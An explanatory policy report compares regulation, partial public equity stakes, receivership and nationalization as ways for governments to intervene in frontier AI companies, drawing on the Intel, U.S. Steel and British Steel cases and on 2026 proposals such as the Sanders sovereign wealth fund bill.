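# Partial public equity stakes versus receivership as interventions in powerful AI companies

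## Regulation, part-ownership, receivership and nationalization: what each gives the state

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government may worry that such a company's models could help people break into computer networks or design pathogens, that the armed forces could come to depend on them, or that the company could run out of money while hospitals and ministries are using its products. The government has four broad options. It can regulate the company, which means setting rules it must follow while leaving its owners and managers in place. It can become a part-owner. It can have the company placed in receivership, which puts someone in charge of it for a time under legal authority. Or it can nationalize the company, taking both ownership and control.

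Regulation and nationalization are the familiar ends of this range, with partial stakes and receivership between them. People easily mistake either of the middle options for a mild form of nationalization, because those who talk of a state "taking over" or "buying into" a company rarely specify which powers pass to the state.

### What a share carries, and what the terms mean

A share can give its holder two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are claims on dividends, on buybacks (when the company repurchases its own shares) and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Control rights let the holder vote and sometimes also veto decisions, appoint directors or see information that outsiders cannot. An ordinary share carries both, so someone with 100 of a company's 1,000 shares collects a tenth of any dividend and casts a tenth of the votes.

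Companies can also issue classes of shares that separate voting rights from dividends. An investor who holds a tenth of a company's shares in a non-voting class still collects a tenth of the dividend but has no vote. Alphabet's founders hold a class with ten votes a share, so an investor could buy a large part of the company on the stock market and still be outvoted.

A non-controlling stake is a holding that cannot by itself decide who runs the company or how. A clear example is the roughly 2% stake in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in a 2026 deal with the US Commerce Department, listed in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. By contrast, the US government's stake in General Motors was large enough to outvote all the other shareholders. The government put in nearly $50 billion during the financial crisis for about 60% of the company, according to OPB's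 *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

A golden share is a share, often of nominal value, that lets the state veto specified decisions. Britain kept such rights over the defence contractor BAE after privatizing it (Bauerle Danzman 2025, *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?*).

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. In 2025 the US Department of Energy let the mining company Lithium Americas put off loan payments in exchange for warrants for 5% of the company. A warrant brings no votes or dividends until the holder uses it. If the share price never rises above the fixed price, the holder lets the warrant lapse.

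Receivership is temporary control of a company or its assets by a person appointed under law, who displaces the management. When the owner of an office building stops paying the mortgage, a court may appoint a receiver to collect the rents and pay the bills until the building is sold. Conservatorship is temporary control meant to preserve a company and return it to health rather than sell or close it, though it can last for years. The standard American example is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that a federal regulator took charge of in September 2008 and was still running more than fifteen years later.

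Nationalization transfers a company's ownership and control to the state, as happened to British Steel in July 2026.

### The four instruments side by side

| | Regulation | Part-ownership | Receivership | Nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company | Its existing shareholders | Existing shareholders, with the state as a minority holder | Its existing shareholders, on paper | The state |
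| Who manages it | Its own board and executives | Its own board and executives; the state may fill a board seat | The receiver or conservator | Managers whom the state appoints |
| What the state learns | What the rules make the company report, and what inspectors find | Anything from the published accounts to board papers, depending on the terms | The receiver can see everything; the state sees what the receiver passes on | Everything |
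| What the state can forbid | Whatever the rules cover, at every company they cover | Nothing with an ordinary minority holding; listed decisions with a golden share | Through the receiver, almost any act of the company, within the limits of the appointment | Any act of the company |
| How long it lasts | Until lawmakers or regulators change the rules | Until the state sells | Until the receiver returns, sells or closes the company | Until the state sells the company again |
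| What the owners receive | Normally nothing | The price of the shares, which goes to the company if they are new and to the sellers if they are not; nothing if the company gives them away | Nothing for the loss of control; whatever value remains at the end | Usually compensation, often after a dispute over the amount |

Only regulation applies to companies that the state has not singled out. If the state takes a stake in one AI company or puts it into receivership, competitors can still train whatever models they like. Either measure alone therefore does little for a government that is worried about AI in general rather than one company's conduct or solvency.

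The options in the table differ most in what the state learns. A shareholder without information rights sees only the accounts a company publishes, and a privately held AI company may publish none. A receiver holds the company's records and passwords, and therefore its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But a receiver answers to the court or agency that appointed it, and usually has duties to creditors and owners too, so a security ministry won't necessarily get the information the receiver has.

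### Owning without controlling, and controlling without owning

The table treats ownership and management as separate questions because states have held each without the other. The US government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but has no board seat and no governance or information rights. Under the terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government votes with the company's board in nearly all cases. It can therefore gain or lose money on Intel but has almost no power as a shareholder to steer the company.

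The arrangement at U.S. Steel is nearly the reverse. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a single share. According to the law firm Cravath, the share carries extraordinary governance rights but no economic benefit, and the government cannot sell or transfer it. The President may appoint one director, and Trump gave the seat to a Commerce Department lawyer (Trump 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Bauerle Danzman argues that this is not nationalization, because the government took no equity from the owners and stays out of daily operations, but she concludes that the government now controls the company.

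"Controls" is a little strong, because a veto is much less useful for making things happen than for stopping them. It let Trump halt a planned plant shutdown in Granite City, Illinois (Paoli 2025), but Bauerle Danzman herself doubts that the government could force Nippon to invest the further $14 billion it has promised if the company were in financial trouble.

A state can also take control of a company without owning any of it, as Britain did with British Steel. In April 2025, when the company's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, Parliament passed an emergency act that let ministers direct the company's operations. Jingye remained the legal owner, as Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China* describes. This was not receivership, because ministers acted by statute and without a receiver, but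 it affected the owner similarly, since Jingye kept its shares but lost the power to make decisions.

The government had supplied British Steel with £484 million of working capital by May 2026, and Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* reports a National Audit Office estimate that running the company cost about £1.3 million a day. The public was paying to preserve a company that Jingye still owned. Ministers regarded emergency control as a stopgap, and their negotiations with Jingye over a rescue had failed. The state took ownership on 16 July 2026, the day after a nationalization act became law. A government that ran a loss-making AI company on behalf of its owners could expect the same pressure to buy it or close it.

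Nationalization led to a different dispute, over compensation for Jingye, which had paid £70 million for British Steel in 2020. Jingye demanded compensation within days, according to Associated Press' *Chinese company demands compensation from the UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). An independent assessor is to determine the amount, and the government has indicated that it could reduce or refuse payment. On 25 August, Jingye said it still had no substantive answer, as SteelOrbis' *Jingye renews compensation demand following UK nationalization of British Steel* reported.

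### "Soft nationalization", 2024 to 2026

Much of the discussion of how a state might gradually increase its control over AI companies goes back to *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, August 2024), a response to a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to bring all frontier AI research into one state project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke call that outcome, in which the government takes full ownership and control, total nationalization. They thought the government was more likely to take on lesser powers one after another as its national security worries grew, which they called soft nationalization. They stated that this was a forecast and that they weren't recommending any of it.

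They gave three reasons against total nationalization. Policymakers would worry that ending competition among the companies would endanger the American lead. The legal and practical obstacles would be enormous, since several of the parent companies were worth more than $1 trillion each and had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of the business. British Steel, at £70 million, is not a useful precedent for a purchase of that size. Finally, the government could get most of what it wanted by easier means.

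*Soft Nationalization* lists thirteen sets of such powers, each running from mild to severe. The shareholding powers range from a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25%, through golden shares and a voting majority, to a buyout of all the equity. The management powers range from government advisers to government-appointed directors and executives, with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 as the precedent. Receivership has no entry of its own, even though that precedent was a conservatorship. As a result, the list doesn't clearly distinguish taking charge of a company for a limited time, under legal duties and with an exit, from permanently filling seats on its board.

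In a comment on the post, a reader objected that it treated AI as a normal technology, and argued that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. A co-author replied that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. The two positions are compatible, because a terrified government may not be deterred by obstacles that would deter a worried one. Nothing since 2024 has tested how a terrified government would act.

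The forecast has done well for the merely worried case. By late 2026 the US government had not taken ownership of any frontier AI company, but it had become more involved in their affairs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reviews the year's episodes and concludes that the contest has shifted from ownership to authority. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An executive order in June rejected licensing for frontier models but set up a voluntary process for the government to examine them 30 days before release. The government then had access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 temporarily restricted because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. None of these episodes depended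 on who owned shares in the companies, although the Fable 5 affair is weak evidence about who decided what, because many of its details remain classified or disputed.

The Cairo Review describes China's approach as "state steering". Beijing has less need to own private firms because it has so many other ways to control them, from model registration to the allocation of computing power.

Cheng and Katzke look weaker on ideology. They wrote that nationalizing the industry would take a massive ideological shift in a country whose policymakers favoured free markets. The second Trump administration then began acquiring stakes in private companies, through 41 deals by the count of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. One of Cato's analysts told CBS News that the administration did so without approval from Congress. *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, published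 by Cato, reports that 15 of the deals had closed, four had closed in part and 22 had only been announced. Opinion had not shifted in favour of such deals either, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes objections from both the libertarian senator Rand Paul and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Part-ownership therefore did not need an ideological shift, only a president willing to act without one. Whether total nationalization would need one is as open as it was in 2024.

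The paper also describes the pressure for shares as coming from a government anxious about security. In 2026, some of the pressure came from the industry, when OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

The phrase has since come to be used more loosely. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts subsidies, procurement, export controls and equity stakes as the start of nationalization, and concludes that by that definition it has already begun. This is defensible as a description of a trend, but less useful to anyone drafting a measure, because a subsidy, a 5% stake and a compulsory purchase differ on nearly every row of the table above.

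The list of thirteen routes to influence omits informal pressure with no legal instrument behind it, though another commenter on the 2024 post had wondered about it. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's advanced chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he had resigned. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that Trump and his officials had spent the weekend lobbying for it. The government held no stake in the company. The directors made the decision themselves, and there are signs that they were already leaning that way. But they wanted the government to assure them that Huang was not under investigation and posed no national security risk, and Nvidia acknowledged in a statement, quoted in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, that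 they relied on the government's input. Only a government can give such assurance, and it doesn't need to own shares to do so. Trump said afterwards that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia too, but a few per cent of the votes would probably have added little to the influence he had just used.

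## Deciding what a public stake is for

In late November 2026, the day after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia. White House officials then told the news site Semafor that people should take the idea seriously, according to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. It isn't obvious what the stake would be for. Nvidia has plenty of money, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that it does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). It is also unclear how the government would get the shares. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the government obtained its Intel stake by converting grants and has given Nvidia no comparable funding.

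A government can have four reasons to hold shares in an AI company: to give the public a share of the profits, to have a say in what the company does, to make sure the country has advanced AI it can rely on, or to save a company that is running out of money. Each purpose calls for different rights, and a stake that suits one can be nearly useless for another.

### Which rights each purpose needs

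A government that only wants a share of the profits needs cash-flow rights but not votes. It also needs either a large stake or a stake in a very valuable company. Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company* puts 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion, based on a valuation of $852 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, that is a one-time payment of about $125 each. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each person would get about $6 a year.

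The government also can't spend any of its gain on Intel until it sells shares or Intel pays a dividend. Trump told CNBC in July that the government had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months" on Intel. The Business Times reports that Bloomberg put the gain at $27 billion in April, eight months after the deal. The shares have risen further since then.

Influence requires control rights, and the terms attached to the shares matter much more than their number. The government's single share in U.S. Steel gives it vetoes, while its 10% stake in Intel does not give it a board seat. If it held 5% of an AI company in ordinary shares, the other owners could outvote it. To stop the release of a dangerous model, it would need a veto over releases and enough information to know that one was coming, but it would not need dividends.

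A government may instead worry that its country will have no advanced AI of its own, or will lose what it has to a foreign buyer. It then needs the power to block certain sales and relocations, which a golden share can provide. It also needs assured access to the models and computing power in a crisis, for which a contract usually works better. The contract could include a step-in right, a right agreed in advance to take over specified functions when a defined event occurs.

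Canada's investment in Cohere makes most sense as an attempt to secure national capability. Cohere is a Toronto company that trains language models for businesses and governments, and in October 2026 Canada announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in it. The money could help Cohere, a smaller developer, pay for computing power and staff, which a donated stake could not do. But it would not by itself keep the company Canadian, because Cohere's other owners could still agree to sell to an American competitor. Canada does not need shares to block such a sale, because it can already review foreign takeovers under the Investment Canada Act. It would gain more by using the money to bargain for terms the Act does not provide, such as guaranteed access for public bodies and a commitment to keep model weights in the country.

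The Intel deal is a weaker example of buying capability. The $8.9 billion came from funds the government had already set aside under the CHIPS and Science Act and related programmes, so converting it into shares added nothing to the money available for factories. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the CHIPS programme under President Biden, warned that the conversion could put Intel at a cost disadvantage against competitors that receive direct subsidies. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah recounts their criticisms but considers some objections to the deal exaggerated. He argues that depending on Taiwan's TSMC for chips is a security risk that justifies intervention.

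Close observers can disagree about what a stake is for. In May 2026 the US government said it would take stakes worth $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies. The Economist treated this mainly as an investment, while Avi-Yonah thinks control is the more likely motive, because quantum computers threaten the encryption that protects the internet. If he is right, small holdings such as the 2% stake in GlobalFoundries won't achieve much unless they come with special rights.

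A rescue requires cash quickly, and the government should get a claim that ranks ahead of the existing shareholders. Otherwise public money protects investors who had accepted the risk of losing theirs. Warrants let the public gain if the company recovers. The government also needs some power over management while its money is at risk, and a plan for selling its stake.

Fortune (2026) called a public stake in AI companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description is fair if the government pays cash for new shares, but wrong if the shares are donated, because the company then receives no money. A donated stake could still lead to a bailout later, since politicians may hesitate to let a company fail after promising millions of voters a share of it.

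### The American proposals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of public stakes with the Trump administration in early 2025 and suggested that AI companies donate equity to start a fund, according to Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. OpenAI published a broader version in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates the paper to 6 April. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that as machines produce more of an economy's wealth and workers less, most of the gains will go to the machines' owners.

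The fund would invest in a range of companies, including both AI developers and businesses that use AI. AI companies would provide part of the initial capital, but OpenAI did not specify how much. Because its investments would be spread across companies, the fund, unlike a stake in OpenAI alone, could still do well if a competitor took all of OpenAI's customers.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of its equity. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). The goal is for other leading developers to give up similar stakes. The shares might go into "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, or into another vehicle that would reach American households. Axios adds that a deal would likely require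 an act of Congress.

OpenAI had its own reasons to offer the stake. The White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, and Financial Express describes the offer as partly an attempt to ease tensions over that decision. Investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt or a way of gaining favour. Their suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI's motive doesn't change what the shares are worth to the public. The danger is that the government favours OpenAI in return, which would put its interests as an owner in conflict with its duties as a regulator.

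Companies may also feel they have no choice. Primack reports that, according to board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also include advice that the board consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. The full meeting notes remain sealed, but Intel's board was evidently weighing political goodwill as well as money.

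Trump's statements have been vaguer than any of these plans. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and he was open to putting shares into a government-run fund. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that it would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow.

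Trump returned to the subject in an interview on 28 September, which TIME (2026) published on 1 October. He repeated his view that regulation could put AI companies out of business and said he would not nationalize the leading AI laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He added that he often made such deals, and made them for the country rather than himself (TGCOM24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*). These remarks suggest that the purpose is to share gains, but he has not settled on a percentage, a price or voting rights. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in the company.

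The idea that large AI companies should pay a new tax in shares comes from the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. The shares would go to a publicly managed trust with limited governance powers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mainly want revenue to pay for harms such as mass layoffs. Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, supports the plan but thinks its main value is regulatory, so he would add a golden share. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which builds on their work, would create a much larger public stake than either version.

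| Proposal | Size | What the state pays | Votes and board seats | Who holds the shares | Main purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Open | Open; AI companies provide part of the capital | None specified | A national fund | Sharing gains | A company's policy proposal |
| Altman's 5% | 5% of each leading developer | Nothing, as reported | None reported | Household accounts or a public fund | Sharing gains | No agreement announced |
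| Trump's statements | Open | Open | Open | Possibly a government-run fund | Sharing gains | No formal proposal |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | A fraction of each large AI company | Nothing; the shares are a tax | Limited; Avi-Yonah would add a golden share | A public trust | Revenue, with some influence | An academic proposal |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each company covered | Nothing; the shares are a tax | Votes on all its shares, and as many directors as they can elect | A Treasury fund run by a commission | Sharing gains and influence | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |

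### The terms of the Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any corporation or partnership with annual gross receipts of more than $200 million from AI business, which includes AI data centers, their chips and equipment, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The bill therefore reaches well beyond frontier AI companies and would include Nvidia, as well as a warehouse robot maker with annual sales of $201 million.

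Each company would have to issue enough new shares to the Treasury to give it half of the total, so a company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000. This rule would apply separately to every class of shares, so founders could not protect themselves by holding a class with ten votes a share. Whenever the company later issued shares, including shares for employees, it would owe the fund an equal number, so dilution could never reduce the fund's stake below half. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls the tax "one-time", which is misleading for companies that raise money regularly or pay their staff in stock.

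Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days, and the tax would then apply only to the AI company. Alphabet would have to give up Google DeepMind, because a company with other businesses could not own an AI company. The deadline looks unrealistic, since large corporate separations usually take a year or more.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The President would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would use its votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would have to publish its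 votes at least quarterly and could not use them to coordinate the conduct of competing companies.

The payments are less certain than the summary suggests. The summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that an annual payout of 5%, or $350 billion, could give everyone in America more than $1,000. But the Senate text only authorizes Congress to appropriate that amount, so the payments would depend on further legislation. Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

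The fund would also need $350 billion in cash each year. AI companies do not typically pay dividends, as Avi-Yonah notes, and the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because the private owners of the other half would receive the same amount. For comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, according to Fortune. The commission could choose to sell shares, but that would shrink the public's holding.

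If the companies' value fell, the fund's shares would lose value like every other shareholder's, and the annual payout would fall too. According to the summary, the companies rather than the federal government would bear the losses, but this is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, which deals with part of the worry about a bailout raised in Fortune.

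Republicans were sceptical of the proposal, and Dlouhy and colleagues expected it to struggle to pass a closely divided Congress, even leaving aside constitutional objections to a tax paid in shares.

### Whether half of a company is a controlling stake

Exactly half of the votes is a borderline case, and whether it gives control depends on who owns the other half.

If one founder owned the other half of the shares, every contested vote would end in a tie. But in a company with thousands of shareholders, some never vote. Suppose the fund has 1,000 votes and the other owners together have 1,000 but cast only 900. The fund then has about 53% of the votes cast. In most American companies the candidates with the most votes win the board seats, so the fund could fill all of them. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, and does not cap that number at half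 the board.

A different version might guarantee equal numbers of public and private directors, which would give the state shared control of the company. Neither side could appoint a chief executive without the other's consent, and public directors who voted together could block a budget, a model release or a sale of the company. The stake would pass the literal test for a non-controlling holding because the state could not appoint a chief executive alone, but calling it "non-controlling" would be misleading.

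Other parts of the bill would increase public control. Its public directors could put the commission's goals ahead of the company's financial interests without being liable. A company that underpaid the tax would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%, which could give the fund a majority. The bill is better understood as a plan for half-ownership with substantial public control than as a larger version of Altman's 5%.

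### Whether a tax would do the same job

If the aim is to share gains, a government should first ask whether it needs shares. The economist Dean Baker has described the corporate tax as a partnership, as Avi-Yonah recounts. The US government takes 21% of a company's profit and lets the company use its losses to reduce later taxes. Baker concluded that companies could give the government stock instead of paying the tax. Conversely, a suitable tax can give the government what it would have received from stock.

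The closest match is between a silent share, which carries no votes, and a cash-flow tax. A state with a silent share of *s* puts up a fraction *s* of every new investment and receives the same fraction of the returns. A cash-flow tax at rate *s* applies to what the company takes in minus what it spends, including spending on investment. With full loss relief, the state pays the company a fraction *s* of any shortfall.

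Suppose the tax rate is 20%, and a company with no other income spends $10 billion on a data center in the first year and receives $15 billion from it in the second. As a silent shareholder with a 20% stake, the state would put in $2 billion and later collect $3 billion. Under the tax, the state would pay the company $2 billion in the first year, which is 20% of its shortfall, and collect $3 billion in the second. The state gains $1 billion either way, or loses $800 million if the data center brings in only $6 billion.

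The result changes if the state takes its share of the returns without contributing to the investment:

| Billions of dollars, at 20% | State, first year | State, second year | Private owners' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent share, with the state investing alongside | −2 | +3 | +4 |
| Cash-flow tax with full loss relief | −2 | +3 | +4 |
| Free share of the new investment | 0 | +3 | +2 |

In the third row, the private owners pay the whole $10 billion and keep 80% of the returns. They would turn down a project that brought in $11 billion, because they would get back only $8.8 billion, even though the project as a whole is profitable. To recover their money, they need returns of at least 1/(1 − *s*) times the cost, where *s* is the public share of the returns. That is 1.25 times the cost when the public share is 20%, and twice the cost when it is 50%.

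Under the Sanders bill, when a company sold new shares to investors, the fund would receive an equal number free. A company raising $10 billion this way would need a project worth at least $20 billion to leave its existing private owners no worse off. This problem does not arise when a company reinvests its own profits, because half of those profits already belong to the fund. Borrowing does not create it in the same way, because lenders receive no shares. Companies would therefore have a reason to borrow more, and those that depend on selling shares to cover their losses would suffer most.

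A one-time gift of existing shares, such as Altman's 5%, does not discourage new investment in this way unless owners expect the government to demand more later. It gives the state a share of the returns on investments that others have already paid for. A new cash-flow tax would also do this, because companies could not deduct what they had spent before it began.

Shares and taxes still differ in practice, beginning with when the money arrives. Under full loss relief at a 20% tax rate, a company losing $20 billion a year would receive $4 billion a year from the state, which few legislatures would approve. The American corporate tax instead makes companies carry most losses forward, and a company that fails may never use them, so the tax discourages risky investment more than one with full loss relief would. Donated shares cost the state nothing during the years of losses. The state can also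 sell them early and collect what investors expect the company to earn later. This would matter if AI put many people out of work, and so reduced revenue from wage taxes, before AI companies became profitable. But each share can be sold only once, and Avi-Yonah points out that a state that keeps selling may eventually have no revenue left.

Shares are also harder to avoid than taxes in one respect. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a company could no longer report large profits to its shareholders and none to the tax authorities, because the state would be one of the shareholders. But the company's other owners could still shortchange the state. They might license a model cheaply to another company they own, and a public fund with no information rights might never find out. The Sanders bill tries to prevent some of this through its separation rules and its rules against moving a company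 abroad.

Dilution can reduce the state's percentage holding but not a tax rate. If the state holds 5% of a company and the company issues a quarter more shares, the state's holding falls to 4%. The holding need not lose value, because the company has the new investors' money. But to keep its 5%, the state would have to buy some of the new shares, which is the contribution the silent shareholder makes in the example. A 20% tax stays at 20% until legislators change it, however many shares the company issues. It also applies to companies founded after it becomes law, without a separate deal for each.

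Owning a stake in a company also differs politically from taxing it. Avi-Yonah warns that if a company partly owned by the public caused serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to stop it. They could also blame a government that only taxed the company, but ownership would make the charge harder to answer.

A government can take revenue from a narrower source than a company's whole profit. A January 2026 licensing rule requires a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China to go to the US government. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* distinguishes getting part of Nvidia's revenue this way from owning part of Nvidia. Axios mentions two other options, a share of AI companies' pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. A token tax would be easy to collect from a company that reported no profit, but the company would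 owe it even if it really was losing money.

Anthropic has proposed ways of sharing gains that do not depend on the government owning a stake in the company. One is capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI, Axios reports. If the government paid for these accounts from taxes, people would own investments in their own names, and no public fund would need to vote on how an AI company is run. Anthropic has also suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, according to the summary of the Sanders bill, so it has not ruled out public ownership in general.

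It will be easier to invest accounts of this kind in AI developers once the developers' shares trade on a stock exchange, because the accounts could then buy shares at the market price without the government negotiating with each company. In November, Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* reported that Anthropic was likely to go public before the end of the year and that OpenAI's president expected his company to be ready in 2027.

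## Acquiring the shares: legal authority, price and dilution

A government can get shares in an AI company in five ways. It can buy them, convert grants it has already promised, accept them as a gift, demand them in exchange for a permit or a loan, or levy a tax that companies pay in shares. The tax needs only an act of Congress. The other four need someone's agreement, although a company that depends on the government for permits and contracts may not feel free to refuse.

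No American statute gives federal agencies a general power to buy shares in companies. Officials need a law that lets them acquire the shares and, if they are paying, money that Congress has appropriated. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, almost no statute expressly allows an agency to take equity as part of a grant, contract or permit, but several are worded so broadly that officials can read them as permitting it.

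### Who must agree, and under what law

The government can buy new shares if the company's board agrees, in which case the company receives the money, or it can buy existing shares from any willing seller. Congress has usually authorized such purchases in a crisis, as in 2008, when it created the program the Treasury used to buy shares in banks and General Motors. The US International Development Finance Corporation has the clearest standing authority, under a 2018 law that lets it buy minority stakes. But Congress set it up to promote economic development around the world, so a stake in OpenAI would fit poorly with its purpose.

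The Defense Production Act is more flexible. It lets the President buy industrial resources and critical technology "without regard to the limitations of existing law", though he cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The Defense Department appears to have used the act in 2025 for its deal with the mining company MP Materials, which gives the government stock and warrants for 15% of the company. An administration might argue that a frontier model is critical technology under the act.

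The government can convert a grant into shares only if it has already made the grant, the law governing the grant is broad enough to allow shares in return, and the company's board consents. Frontier AI companies have raised money mainly from private investors, so the government has few grants to convert.

A gift of shares needs the donor's consent and a law that lets the government keep them. A long-standing statute lets the Treasury accept donated shares if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt. The requirement to sell would not suit Sam Altman's proposal that each leading developer give 5% of its equity. The proposal is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents an annual dividend from the state's oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A fund that held the shares and paid households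 would need a new law.

To get shares in exchange for a permit or loan, a government needs the company's consent and a permitting or lending law that covers the demand. The U.S. government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel through its power to review foreign takeovers for security risks. The law granting that power lets officials negotiate "any agreement or condition" that reduces the risk from the transaction, and Lawfare notes that nothing in it rules out a share.

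| Route | Who must agree | What US law requires | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The board for new shares, the sellers for existing ones | Appropriated money and a law that allows buying shares | Cash, if the shares are new |
| Conversion of grants | The board | A grant law that allows shares in return | Grant money, perhaps sooner or with fewer conditions |
| Donation | The board for new shares, the givers for existing ones | A law that lets the government accept and hold the shares | Nothing, unless the government gives something in return |
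| Exchange for a permit or loan | The board | A permit or lending law that covers the demand | The permit or loan |
| Tax paid in shares | Neither the company nor its owners | A new tax law that meets the constitutional limits on taxation | Nothing |

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also forbids an agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorizes it. A 5% or 10% holding probably doesn't break this rule, because the government does not control the company or use it to carry out an agency's work. A majority stake without an act of Congress would be much riskier.

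### How the Intel deal came about

Intel was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS and Science Act, with awards of up to $7.865 billion for factories and about $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the US government. Intel had received only $2.2 billion when Trump took office. He called the act "a horrible, horrible thing", and his administration held back the rest of the money while it renegotiated the terms.

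On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met him at the White House four days later. By Trump's account, he told Tan that the United States should receive 10% of Intel, and Tan answered, "I would consider that." David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation, and said on 18 August that rejecting it would have consequences he could not predict. The formal terms arrived on 20 August. The directors wanted to renegotiate them, according to minutes in the unsealed court papers cited by the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The board accepted the terms on 22 August, the day Trump had planned to announce a deal.

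Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice of the deal to investors, sets out the shares and the payments:

| | Shares | Price per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued at the closing on 27 August | 274.6 million | $20.74 | $5.695 billion in factory grants |
| Held in escrow until Secure Enclave payments arrive | 158.7 million | $20.00 | Up to $3.175 billion |
| Both together, about 9.9% of Intel | 433.3 million | $20.47 | $8.87 billion |
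| Warrants | 240.5 million | $20.00 | Payable only if the government uses them |

The government paid roughly 17% less than the market price. The Los Angeles Times valued the 433.3 million shares at $10.7 billion at the time, or about $24.70 each.

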